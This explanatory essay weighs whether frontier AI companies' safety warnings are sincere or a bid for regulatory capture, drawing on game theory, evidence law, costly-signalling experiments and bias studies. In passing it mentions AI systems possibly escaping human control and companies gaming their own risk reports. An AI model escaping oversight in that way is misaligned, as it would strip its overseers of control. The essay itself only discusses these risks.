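# Are AI Companies' Safety Warnings Sincere? How to Weigh Claims From People Who Stand to Gain

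## The accusation against the AI companies and the questions it contains

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Several of them warn the public that these systems could help people make biological weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or escape human control, and they ask governments for rules. Critics distrust the request because a rule that a large firm can afford to follow and a small one cannot will shelter the large firm from competition, whatever danger prompted it. Political scientists use the term regulatory capture for the general problem of rules or regulators coming to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Since 2025, American politicians, investors and writers have argued over whether the AI companies mean what they say and how much it would matter if they did.

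On 30 November 2026, four years after the launch of ChatGPT, the leaders of three AI companies spoke within hours of one another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, went less far and endorsed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. That statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), calls on nations to support the principle that humans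 must always retain control over AI systems.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was formerly the White House's "AI czar" and now co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, answered Amodei the same day. "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," he wrote, in a post that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces. He argued that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that the many firms running small custom models cannot. Two days later, *AI leaders beg*, by the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026), drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. "Maybe we should believe them," it said of the companies, noting that they were pleading again, and more loudly, for someone to stop them.

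Sacks had made his charge many times by then. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told a conference in Berkeley that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (PYMNTS). He then published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of AI's direction (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought the company and the administration agreed on a good deal (The Decoder, *Trump's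 AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Within a week Amodei had published a long rebuttal and the investor Reid Hoffman had defended Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Neither had much effect on Sacks, and in August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that he was repeating the charge on his podcast.

### Three questions

An accusation like this combines the questions of whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the warning is true, and whether the rule he proposes is a good one. The answers often differ, and settling one question may not settle the others.

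People can be sincere and wrong. About fifty years ago the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making with a group at the Hebrew University. He asked everyone to write down privately when they would hand the finished book to the Ministry of Education. Every estimate was between a year and a half and two and a half years, and nobody had any reason to give an insincere answer. But one member of the group, an expert on curricula, knew that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven or eight years. The group carried on despite this evidence. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman says the record of the other teams was the correct answer.

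Doubtful motives do not make a warning false, as Sacks has in effect said himself. In May 2025, according to Freedom Bunker, he called loss of control over AI and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", but objected that Anthropic was inflating them beyond the evidence to serve an "agenda". Even if he is right about the agenda, the danger is no larger or smaller because of it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no models to sell, told Burnham in November 2026 that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though it described itself as "highly uncertain". That assessment may be mistaken, but proof that Amodei was marketing a product would not show that it is.

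Even when a danger is real, the rule meant to address it can be bad. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also tells readers to keep Anthropic and OpenAI from writing the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that laws aimed at a few frontier companies may be necessary today. But they call such laws "wholly incomplete" because AI depends on markets in data, cloud computing, search and app stores that Congress never regulated.

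The capture charge applies most directly to the rule. An analyst can study whether audits cost a start-up proportionally more than they cost Anthropic by looking at prices and exemptions, without knowing anyone's motives. Sacks usually presents the charge as a claim about motive too, but he has wavered on that. In March 2026 he allowed that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, most of his case against the company's honesty fails, though his objection to the rule still stands.

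### Four readings of the warnings

Sacks, the French AI researcher Yann LeCun and the academic Gary Marcus all treat the warnings as strategic positioning, meaning statements made for advantage, whether or not the speaker believes them. Sacks gave his fullest version of this argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so if their unreleased models frighten them, they can "go ahead" and slow down without permission, an antitrust exemption or an approval process. He argued that slowing down would also serve their interests, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous liability claims and customers prefer models that behave predictably. They would earn goodwill if they simply slowed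 down, he wrote, but if they held out for their favourite rules, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

That test is broadly fair, though Sacks did not say how much a company would have to slow down to pass it. On 30 November Amodei reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Sacks repeated the accusation within hours. In Sacks's defence, six weeks is a short delay, and Amodei was still asking for the law.

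He also argued more bluntly, to CBS News in September, that it makes no sense to run a frontier AI company if you think frontier AI will end humanity, a remark reported in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Amodei's answer is that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, that several groups can build it, and that a careful company at the front pulls the others towards better practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". This answer makes his conduct consistent with sincere fear, but it would also be a convenient belief for someone who wanted to build AI anyway, so it does little to persuade a listener who already suspects him.

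LeCun has argued along similar lines to Sacks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a June 2026 AFP report in The Star. In the same report, Marcus suggests that the warnings are aimed at a different audience. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, and he said that their talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", an effort to soothe a public that was turning against AI. People tend to cite the two theories together, but they lead to different predictions. A capture strategy succeeds only if a law passes, while marketing works as soon as it impresses investors and the public, even if no law ever passes.

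Sacks is an interested party himself. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Anyone who discounts Amodei's testimony because he is an interested party should discount Sacks's too.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he is saying, but distrusts him anyway. Karpf argues that good intentions "are easily warped in utterly predictable ways" and observes that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic. He also doubts the depth of Amodei's worry, writing, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Psychologists would call this self-serving bias, the tendency to sincerely believe what benefits oneself. Karpf does not credit Altman or Elon Musk,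 who had both welcomed Amodei's essay, with the same sincerity, so on his account the question of whether "the companies" are sincere has no single answer. Amodei, by contrast, writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, makes the opposite complaint. He thinks the warnings are sincere, backs most of what Amodei wants from Congress, and calls the standard that Anthropic holds up as the "top" of its race "woefully inadequate". But he doubts Amodei's assurances that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz can find no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would notice if that turned out to be wrong. Amodei "has to take this position", he writes, since nothing else would justify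 the company's strategy. This is also an accusation of motivated belief, but it is awkward for Sacks's side of the argument because here commercial interest gives a company a reason to understate the danger. Mowshowitz's doubts about the rules are practical. He asks who audits the risk reports and what would stop a company from gaming them. In *AI #197*, one of his weekly round-ups, he goes further and says that without a good plan for even a well-behaved superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

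Some people think the warnings deserve belief as they stand. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the industry was "gambling with our lives", a phrase that Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes while attacking him. Coxon wants people to believe in the danger, which is different from wanting them to trust the companies. VandeHei and Allen come closer to asking for that trust. They write that businesses have nearly always fought limits on competition and these businesses are begging for them, so the builders must really doubt their own ability to control what they are making. The columnists are relying on the same idea as courts and historians, who give extra weight to a statement against interest, one that harms the person who makes it. The argument works only if the limits would hurt the companies that ask for them. Sacks denies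 that they would in his point about fixed costs, and much of the dispute depends on who is right.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, made a more limited claim than the Axios columnists. After many years of "weighing corporate BS", he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", but he left open whether they were right. He described a future in which AI keeps failing at simple tasks and needs human supervision for most of its work.

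### Inside view and outside view

The disputants also reason in different ways, as an episode from Kahneman's textbook project illustrates. Everyone on the team wrote down an estimate of how long the book would take, and the curriculum expert's fell in the same range as the others. Minutes later he told Kahneman how other teams had fared, which implied a time three or four times as long. When Kahneman asked how their own group compared with those teams, the expert said it was slightly below average. He had known all of this when he wrote his estimate, but it hadn't come to mind while he was thinking about their own book.

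Kahneman and Dan Lovallo set out the distinction in a 1993 paper. Taking the inside view means judging a case from its own details, including the mechanism, the arguments and the specific evidence. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of those details and looking at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". Forecasters call this set of past cases the reference class. The textbook had an obvious reference class, but many problems do not. For those, Kahneman advised in the 2023 interview, pick several classes, compare their statistics, and think harder if they disagree. People disagree about which past cases resemble the AI companies.

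Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wants people to stop using both terms. His *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend line, deferring to surveys of experts, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thinks the looser methods benefit undeservedly from the good reputation that reference classes earned in forecasting research. In one example that is especially relevant here, someone hears that a speaker has a stake and shifts his estimate to correct for the bias. That person is choosing the size of the shift by intuition and has probably not looked for biases that push the other way, one of which Mowshowitz has pointed out.

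One reader of the post objected that people also misuse the word "truth", yet nobody proposes to retire it. Another still used both terms and thought they marked a real difference between methods that look at patterns and the general shape of things and methods that look at mechanisms and causes, with neither kind inherently better. Kokotajlo conceded that a milder rule, to say which method you mean, was very sensible, but he stood by the stronger one. The milder rule is enough for judging the AI companies, and applying it to the four readings is revealing.

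Those who see the warnings as positioning rely on the outside view, comparing AI with other regulated industries. Townhall's argument that this is regulatory capture starts with the airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk carrier in forty years, and then turns to health insurers and the Affordable Care Act. Sacks likewise warns that American regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft. His fixed-cost argument takes an inside view of the rule. He has less to say about the danger and admits, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

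Karpf also relies on the outside view. He says history shows exactly how it turns out when an industry shapes its own regulation, and he likens outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. But he also gives a mechanism: an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the staff around him will sooner or later apply for a job at the company. Mowshowitz takes the inside view almost wholly, asking of each of Amodei's proposals what would make it effective. Coxon also argues from the inside view, using knowledge of the company that his audience cannot check. The Axios columnists mostly defer to the people who build the technology, and add a rough generalisation about how businesses behave.

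Kahneman would have wanted numbers, like the curriculum expert's estimate that about 40 per cent of the teams never finished. Kokotajlo reserves the term "reference class" for larger samples of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, two industries picked because capture happened there are an analogy, and so is one auditor picked because it failed. To produce a figure comparable to the expert's, a critic of the AI companies would have to count the industries that asked for regulation or warned about their own products, including those whose warnings proved right.

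## What a warning from an interested party can tell a listener

The reply "he profits from it" shifts the argument from the claim to the person who made it, but whether an AI system can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't depend on who gives the warning. Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of its origin. C. S. Lewis mocked the habit in the 1940s as "Bulverism". A Bulverist assumes his opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how he came to be wrong.

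Lawyers ask expert witnesses who is paying them, and juries are right to care about the answer. How much a speaker's financial interest matters depends on how much the listener has to take on trust. If Amodei argues from published test results, anyone can check the results and the reasoning, and his shareholding is irrelevant. If he describes what he has seen inside his own company, Sacks, like nearly everyone else, has only his word. That word is weaker evidence if Amodei would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

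The likelihood ratio measures this loss. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A smoke alarm that sounds in nine fires out of ten, and on one day in a thousand without a fire, has a ratio of 900. An alarm that never stops ringing has a ratio of 1, so its owner learns nothing from it. A listener multiplies the ratio by his earlier odds that the claim is true to get his new odds. A probability of 30 per cent is the same as odds of 30 to 70, so evidence with a ratio of 2 gives odds of 60 to 70, or a probability of about 46 per cent.

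### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 2,000 people each have a chance to warn the public of some danger. Half are sincere and warn only when they believe the danger is real. The other half are strategic and always warn, because they gain from it. The danger is real in 30 per cent of cases in both groups, since a speaker's honesty doesn't affect whether it exists. The sincere speakers are imperfect judges, so 90 per cent of them warn when the danger is real, but 50 per cent also warn when it isn't. Half of the sincere speakers who warn then do something costly, such as giving up a profitable product, as do one in ten of the strategic ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for AI companies.

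| Speaker and danger | People | Warn | Warn and then pay a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, danger real | 300 | 270 | 135 |
| Sincere, no danger | 700 | 350 | 175 |
| Strategic, danger real | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| Strategic, no danger | 700 | 700 | 70 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,620 | 410 |

In this example, a warning should make a listener trust the speaker less and worry a little more about the danger. The public hears 1,620 warnings, of which 620 come from sincere speakers, so the chance that someone who warns is sincere is 38 per cent. That is down from 50 per cent before the warning, because strategic speakers warn more readily. The danger is real behind 570 of the warnings, or 35 per cent, up from 30 per cent. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Speakers warn in 95 per cent of the cases where the danger is real and 75 per cent of the cases where it isn't, a ratio of about 1.27, and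 multiplying odds of 30 to 70 by 1.27 gives a probability of 35 per cent.

Sincere warners are five times as likely as strategic ones to make the sacrifice. Of the 410 people who warn and then make it, 310 are sincere, so the sincere share rises from 38 to 76 per cent. But the danger is real in only 165 of those 410 cases, or 40 per cent.

The estimated risk changes so little because the act depends only on what the speaker believes. Even a listener who knew for certain that a warning was sincere would put the risk at 44 per cent, because the danger is real behind 270 of the 620 sincere warnings. In this example, no sacrifice, however large, can raise the estimate above that figure, because a sacrifice can only remove doubts about sincerity.

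Evidence of insincerity has just as little effect on the listener's estimate of the risk. In the example, 1,210 people warn and then give up nothing. Only 26 per cent of them are sincere, but the danger is real in 33 per cent of their cases. If a leaked email proved that a speaker was wholly strategic, the listener's estimate would return to the 30 per cent he started with, and he would need evidence about the danger itself to go lower.

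If someone then runs an independent test, one whose result depends on the danger and not on the speaker, the result might be four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds were 165 to 245 after the costly act, and this result raises them to 660 to 245, or 73 per cent. The test alone would have taken a listener who had never heard of the speaker from 30 to 63 per cent. Costly acts are far better evidence of what a speaker believes than of whether the belief is true, so someone who wants to know about the danger will usually learn more from a fairly good test than from a very impressive sacrifice.

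The ceiling of 44 per cent follows from the assumption that sincere speakers raise a false alarm half the time. If they did so one time in ten, knowing that a speaker was sincere would raise the listener's estimate of the risk to 79 per cent. The value of sincerity therefore depends on how well sincere people judge. The example also assumes that sincere speakers make sacrifices regardless of how good their evidence is. If they made large sacrifices only when the evidence was strong, the size of a sacrifice would also be some evidence of the danger, though the listener would still be relying on the speakers' reading of the evidence.

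### Cheap talk

The example assumed that strategic speakers always warn. Game theorists try to work out what an interested speaker would say, and what a listener who understood that interest would believe. Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that a speaker can make without effort or expense, and without penalty if it proves false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a Sender who knows something that a Receiver doesn't. The Sender sends a message, and the Receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

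To illustrate their result, again with invented numbers, suppose that the danger from an AI system is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and that only the company knows where. The government wants restrictions that match the danger. The company, in line with Sacks's view, wants restrictions 10 points stricter because they hurt its rivals. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual restrictions and the ones it wants.

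If the government believed the company's figures, the company would add 10 to every one of them. A government that knew this would subtract 10, so the company would add 20, and exact figures would soon be worthless. A coarser report can still be credible. Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above, and the government responds with restrictions of 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A company that finds a danger of exactly 30 would like restrictions of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65. Below 30 it does better by saying "low" and above 30 by saying "high", so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted restrictions only 2 points too strict, it could credibly distinguish five levels of danger. If it wanted them 25 or more points too strict, the government could learn nothing from what it said.

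Crawford and Sobel proved, under standard assumptions, that in every equilibrium the Sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and in effect reports only which band the truth falls in. They also found that these reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences grow more alike, provided that both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium.

On this account, a listener should expect a vague warning from a well-informed company with a moderate bias, so vagueness alone doesn't show that the company is hiding something. But the theory assumes the listener knows which way the bias runs, and people disagree about that in the AI debate. Sacks thinks the companies have reason to exaggerate the danger, while Mowshowitz thinks they have reason to understate it. A government that couldn't tell who was right wouldn't know whether to adjust the company's figure up or down.

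The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses. Silence then becomes informative, since a listener can reasonably suspect that a company that withholds a test result didn't like it. An AI company that lets outsiders rerun its tests comes closer to these conditions, so its motives matter less.

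### Advice against the adviser's bias

In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) modeled how a rational politician uses imperfect advice and questioned whether a neutral adviser is the obvious choice for anyone who wants the truth. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied the model to three episodes in foreign policy and summarized its main point, that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of harm in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

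*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's model. A policy maker is deciding whether to go ahead with a project, and an adviser knows its true value. Suppose that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10. A neutral adviser says no whenever the value is below zero, so his "no" implies an average value of −5. An adviser who would gain 5 if the project went ahead says no only when the value is below −5. His "no" implies an average of −7.5, so it is worse news than the neutral adviser's. But his "yes" implies an average of only 2.5, compared with 5 for the neutral adviser. An adviser who stood to gain more than 10 would recommend every project, so the policy maker would learn nothing from his advice.

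People can still do better with advisers who agree with them. Letterie and Swank found that a policy maker who leans slightly towards a project should ignore an adviser who is hostile enough to it, since his "no" is too predictable to change her mind. The adviser who helps her most shares her leaning exactly. Calvert had also concluded that a rational decision maker should, in some reasonable circumstances, prefer advice from like-minded people, even if it is no easier to get than other advice. But Letterie and Swank show that when the policy maker has to persuade a sceptical parliament, she has reason to pick an adviser closer to the sceptics. By the same reasoning, a technology investor who had come to fear AI would persuade Sacks's allies more easily than Amodei does.

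Ordinary people seem to discount predictable advice. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) used daily polls of 32,014 newspaper readers to study endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. It compared readers polled before their paper's endorsement with readers polled after it, and estimated each paper's political leaning from its owners and from its readers' preferences before the endorsement. Endorsements moved readers towards the recommended candidate, but a left-leaning paper that endorsed the Democrat had less influence than a neutral or right-leaning paper that did so, and the same was true in reverse for Republicans. The most biased papers had little or no influence. Predictable endorsements shifted preferences by less than 1 per cent and surprising ones by up to 3 per cent, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect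 election study shows* (2008). The study shows that voters discount in the right direction, but not whether they discount by the right amount.

Sacks is a technology investor who wants light regulation, so a listener would expect him to attack proposed rules. His concession that loss of control over AI is a legitimate worry runs against that bias, so by Calvert's reasoning a listener should give it more weight than his attacks. The warnings of AI executives are harder to weigh this way because people disagree about which way the executives are biased.

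Courts have long experience with this problem. They normally refuse to hear second-hand statements because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, allows an exception in American federal courts if that person is unavailable. His statement must also have been so contrary to his financial interests, or so likely to expose him to legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if he "believed it to be true". The reason given in the leading case, in a passage reproduced by FindLaw, is that even people who aren't especially honest seldom incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. According to a report from New Jersey Courts, that state's broader rule also counts harm to a speaker's "social interest" and applies whether or not he is available to testify.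 Under that test, a researcher who loses friends and standing over what he says about his employer has spoken against his interest even if he loses no money.

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), also limits how much credit a speaker can earn, because it requires judges to apply the exception one remark at a time. If a man confesses to driving the getaway car and adds that his friend planned the robbery, the exception covers only what he said about driving. An AI executive's speech calls for the same treatment. He may say that his product could escape human control, that his company is unusually careful, and that Congress should require audits. The remark about his product is most likely to hurt him, while the remark about his company's care promotes the company. The audits he requests would either hurt his company or give it an advantage, depending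 on who is right about the fixed costs.

The legal test is whether the speaker believed what he said. Courts can usually infer from this that the statement is true, because people who admit to a debt or a robbery know whether they owe the money or committed the crime. Amodei has firsthand knowledge of what his models did in last month's tests, but not of what a superintelligence would do. If his warnings are statements against interest, they are good evidence about the tests and about what he believes, but much weaker evidence about the future. The federal rule requires corroboration even for confessions when they are offered in a criminal case.

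### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act or promise that an insincere speaker would find too expensive to copy. The economist Michael Spence formalized the idea mathematically in 1973, using education as his example. He assumed that schooling did not make workers more productive but cost able people less than others, so employers could infer ability from a diploma. In 1976 he contrasted this with what he called a contingent contract, in which the seller's terms depend on the quality that the buyer later observes. A guarantee, for example, costs a seller little if the goods are sound but a great deal if they break.

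In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon brought both ideas into international relations. A government sinks costs when it spends money it cannot get back, whatever it does next. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a threat in public.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's pair is defined by two properties: whether the speaker incurs the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what he does afterwards. Crossing these gives four combinations, of which earlier scholars had named only two. Quek called the other two installment costs, which the speaker will incur in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which he incurs now but can offset if he keeps his word. In one of Quek's examples, packing a suitcase during a quarrel is a reducible cost, because the effort isn't wasted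 if the person does move out.

*Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four kinds to AI. The examples below come from it.

| Kind of cost | When the speaker pays | Effect of his later conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building facilities for testing AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | He pays only if he breaks his word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
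| Installment | Later | None | Verifying AI systems continuously, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | He recovers some of the cost if he keeps his word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Interpretable models belong in the last row because a company that invests in them benefits if it later uses them to check its systems carefully. A company that planned to release its systems unchecked would gain much less from the investment.

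CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off "if they back down". This definition fits a public promise but not a testing facility, because the company has spent the money on the building whether or not it later backs down. CSET also warns that businesses may think about costs differently from governments, and that organisations sometimes send signals unintentionally.

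Most real acts combine several kinds of signal. Suppose a company invites outside examiners into its offices for five years. It sinks the cost of preparing the offices and vetting the examiners, and it will pay for their access in installments. If it has announced the arrangement publicly, it has also tied its hands. The installments are the weak point if the company can quietly end the examiners' access after a year. Quek distinguishes installments like these, which a speaker could stop paying, from those he cannot escape. He argues that a signal of the first kind may need tied hands to support it, such as a contract with a penalty for leaving early.

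### Quek's experiments

Quek tested whether the four kinds of cost make a threat more believable. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All of them read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one kind of cost and a level of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had paid the cost and could never recover it. In the reducible version, X would get the cost back if it carried out the threat. People then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 ("very unlikely") to 6 ("very likely").

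| Kind of cost | Average rating, cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 | p-value, 0 against 2 | p-value, 0 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.111 | below 0.001 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.257 | 0.035 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.564 | 0.147 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the cost had no effect. By that measure, low costs added credibility only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, average ratings were slightly lower with a cost of 2 than with no cost, though the difference could be due to chance. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, since the sender could have accepted a higher cost and chose not to. If the same is true of companies, one that makes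 a small sacrifice when everyone can see that it could have made a larger one may gain nothing from it.

There is strong evidence that high costs added credibility when they were sunk or reducible, and weaker evidence for tied hands. Quek claims in his abstract that high costs can improve credibility for all four kinds, but a high installment cost differed significantly only from a low one (p = 0.040), not from a zero one. Since he made twelve comparisons, p-values of 0.035 and 0.040 could easily be luck.

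Comparisons between rows of the table are also riskier than comparisons within a row. A cost of zero is the same thing in all four experiments, yet the average ratings in the zero-cost column run from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned people to the experiments at random, so the wording presumably caused much of that gap, which is almost three times the effect of a high tied-hands cost. The table therefore doesn't show that tied hands at no cost persuade people better than sunk costs at a high one.

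Cheap talk also had some effect. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of people found the costless threat credible. In Quek's earlier games with real incentives, a costless threat deterred 51 per cent of players online and 56 per cent in a laboratory. Players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs in those games, so the signal was informative, but opponents who saw it were no more likely to give way.

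These experiments measure what listeners believe, and listeners can believe a liar. They also concern threats, which the speaker has the power to carry out. An AI company that promises to stop at some level of danger is in a similar position, but one that predicts a catastrophe isn't, because no payment by the company can make the prediction come true. Quek also told participants exactly how much each signal cost, whereas people in the AI debate often disagree about the size of the cost.

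### When the cost also buys something

All of this assumes that an insincere speaker wouldn't find the signal worth sending. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain how this assumption can fail. They ask how a country with an overwhelming lead in AI could assure its rivals that it wouldn't exploit that lead, and they conclude that sunk costs are a poor way to do this. A country that secretly planned to attack would gain even more from looking restrained than a peaceful one would, so it would be willing to bear the same sunk costs. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

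The argument also applies to companies that sell trust. Suppose giving up a product costs a company $100 million, but the resulting reputation for responsibility brings in $150 million of business from cautious customers. A cynical company would make the sacrifice as readily as a worried one, so a listener couldn't use it to tell them apart. In the worked example, if strategic speakers made the sacrifice as often as sincere ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the probability that the speaker is sincere would stay at 38 per cent and the risk at 35 per cent. If strategic speakers had more to gain and made the sacrifice 70 per cent of the time, it would count against the speaker, lowering the probability of sincerity to 31 per cent.

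Sacks's test of sincerity was whether frightened companies would slow down without waiting for a law, but he also argued that slowing down would serve their interests. If so, even a company with no fear would have good reason to slow down, and doing so would prove little about its sincerity. A company that refused would still fail the test, and its refusal would be harder to explain because it would be giving up both safety and profit. If Sacks is wrong and slowing down is expensive, a company that does it gives much stronger evidence of sincerity.

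Promises have a different weakness. Patell and Guest note that tied hands work only if breaking the promise would hurt even an aggressive actor more than it would help. Anger from customers and politicians might restrain an AI company today, but it might not if the company built a system that put it far ahead of its competitors. A company's intentions can also change, since a founder may make a sincere promise and then lose control to shareholders who never made it.

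Patell and Guest regard reducible costs as one of the more promising signals because they create a material reason to behave well and don't depend on anyone's indignation. One version is escrow, in which a neutral party holds assets that the owner recovers by honouring a commitment and forfeits by breaking it. An AI company could deposit money that it would lose if it released a model without agreed tests. A company that meant to run the tests would expect to get its money back, so the deposit would cost it much less than it would cost a company that planned to skip them. The deposit would have to be very large, however, to outweigh the profits from leading the AI industry, and Patell and Guest describe such arrangements between states as largely unprecedented.

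A listener judging a company's sacrifice needs to estimate both what the company gave up and what it got in return. A company can gain very little goodwill from a sacrifice it never expected the public to learn about, so an old email showing that it had privately given up revenue would be better evidence of what its leaders believed than an equally large sacrifice announced to the press.

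## Experiments on sincere judgement under a conflict of interest

An email like that would show what a company's leaders believed, but not how they came to believe it. Karpf suspects that Amodei honestly believes whatever suits Anthropic, and reading Amodei's essays can't settle whether Karpf is right. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people different interests and see whether their beliefs follow.

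### Two sides reading one case file

In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues built several experiments on one lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In one of them, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) randomly assigned 98 MBA students to be either the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, or the defendant. Both sides knew they were reading the same 27 pages of testimony and witness reports. They had half an hour to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. The judge had awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know this.

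Before bargaining, each student guessed the award. A close guess earned money or marks, so nobody had a reason to skew it. Even so, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than the defendants they faced. In the research group's earlier experiments with this case, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'.

The students also acted on these beliefs at their own expense. The two guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't. Someone who was only posturing would have had good reason to stop as the legal fees mounted.

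A conflict of interest seems to bias people mostly while they are reading the evidence. In an earlier experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), some people learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Those pairs disagreed much less about the award and settled more often than pairs who knew from the start, though they had just as much to gain or lose. A review of the experiments, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2012) describes a similar effect, in which people assigned a role discount evidence that conflicts with it and don't correct for having done so.

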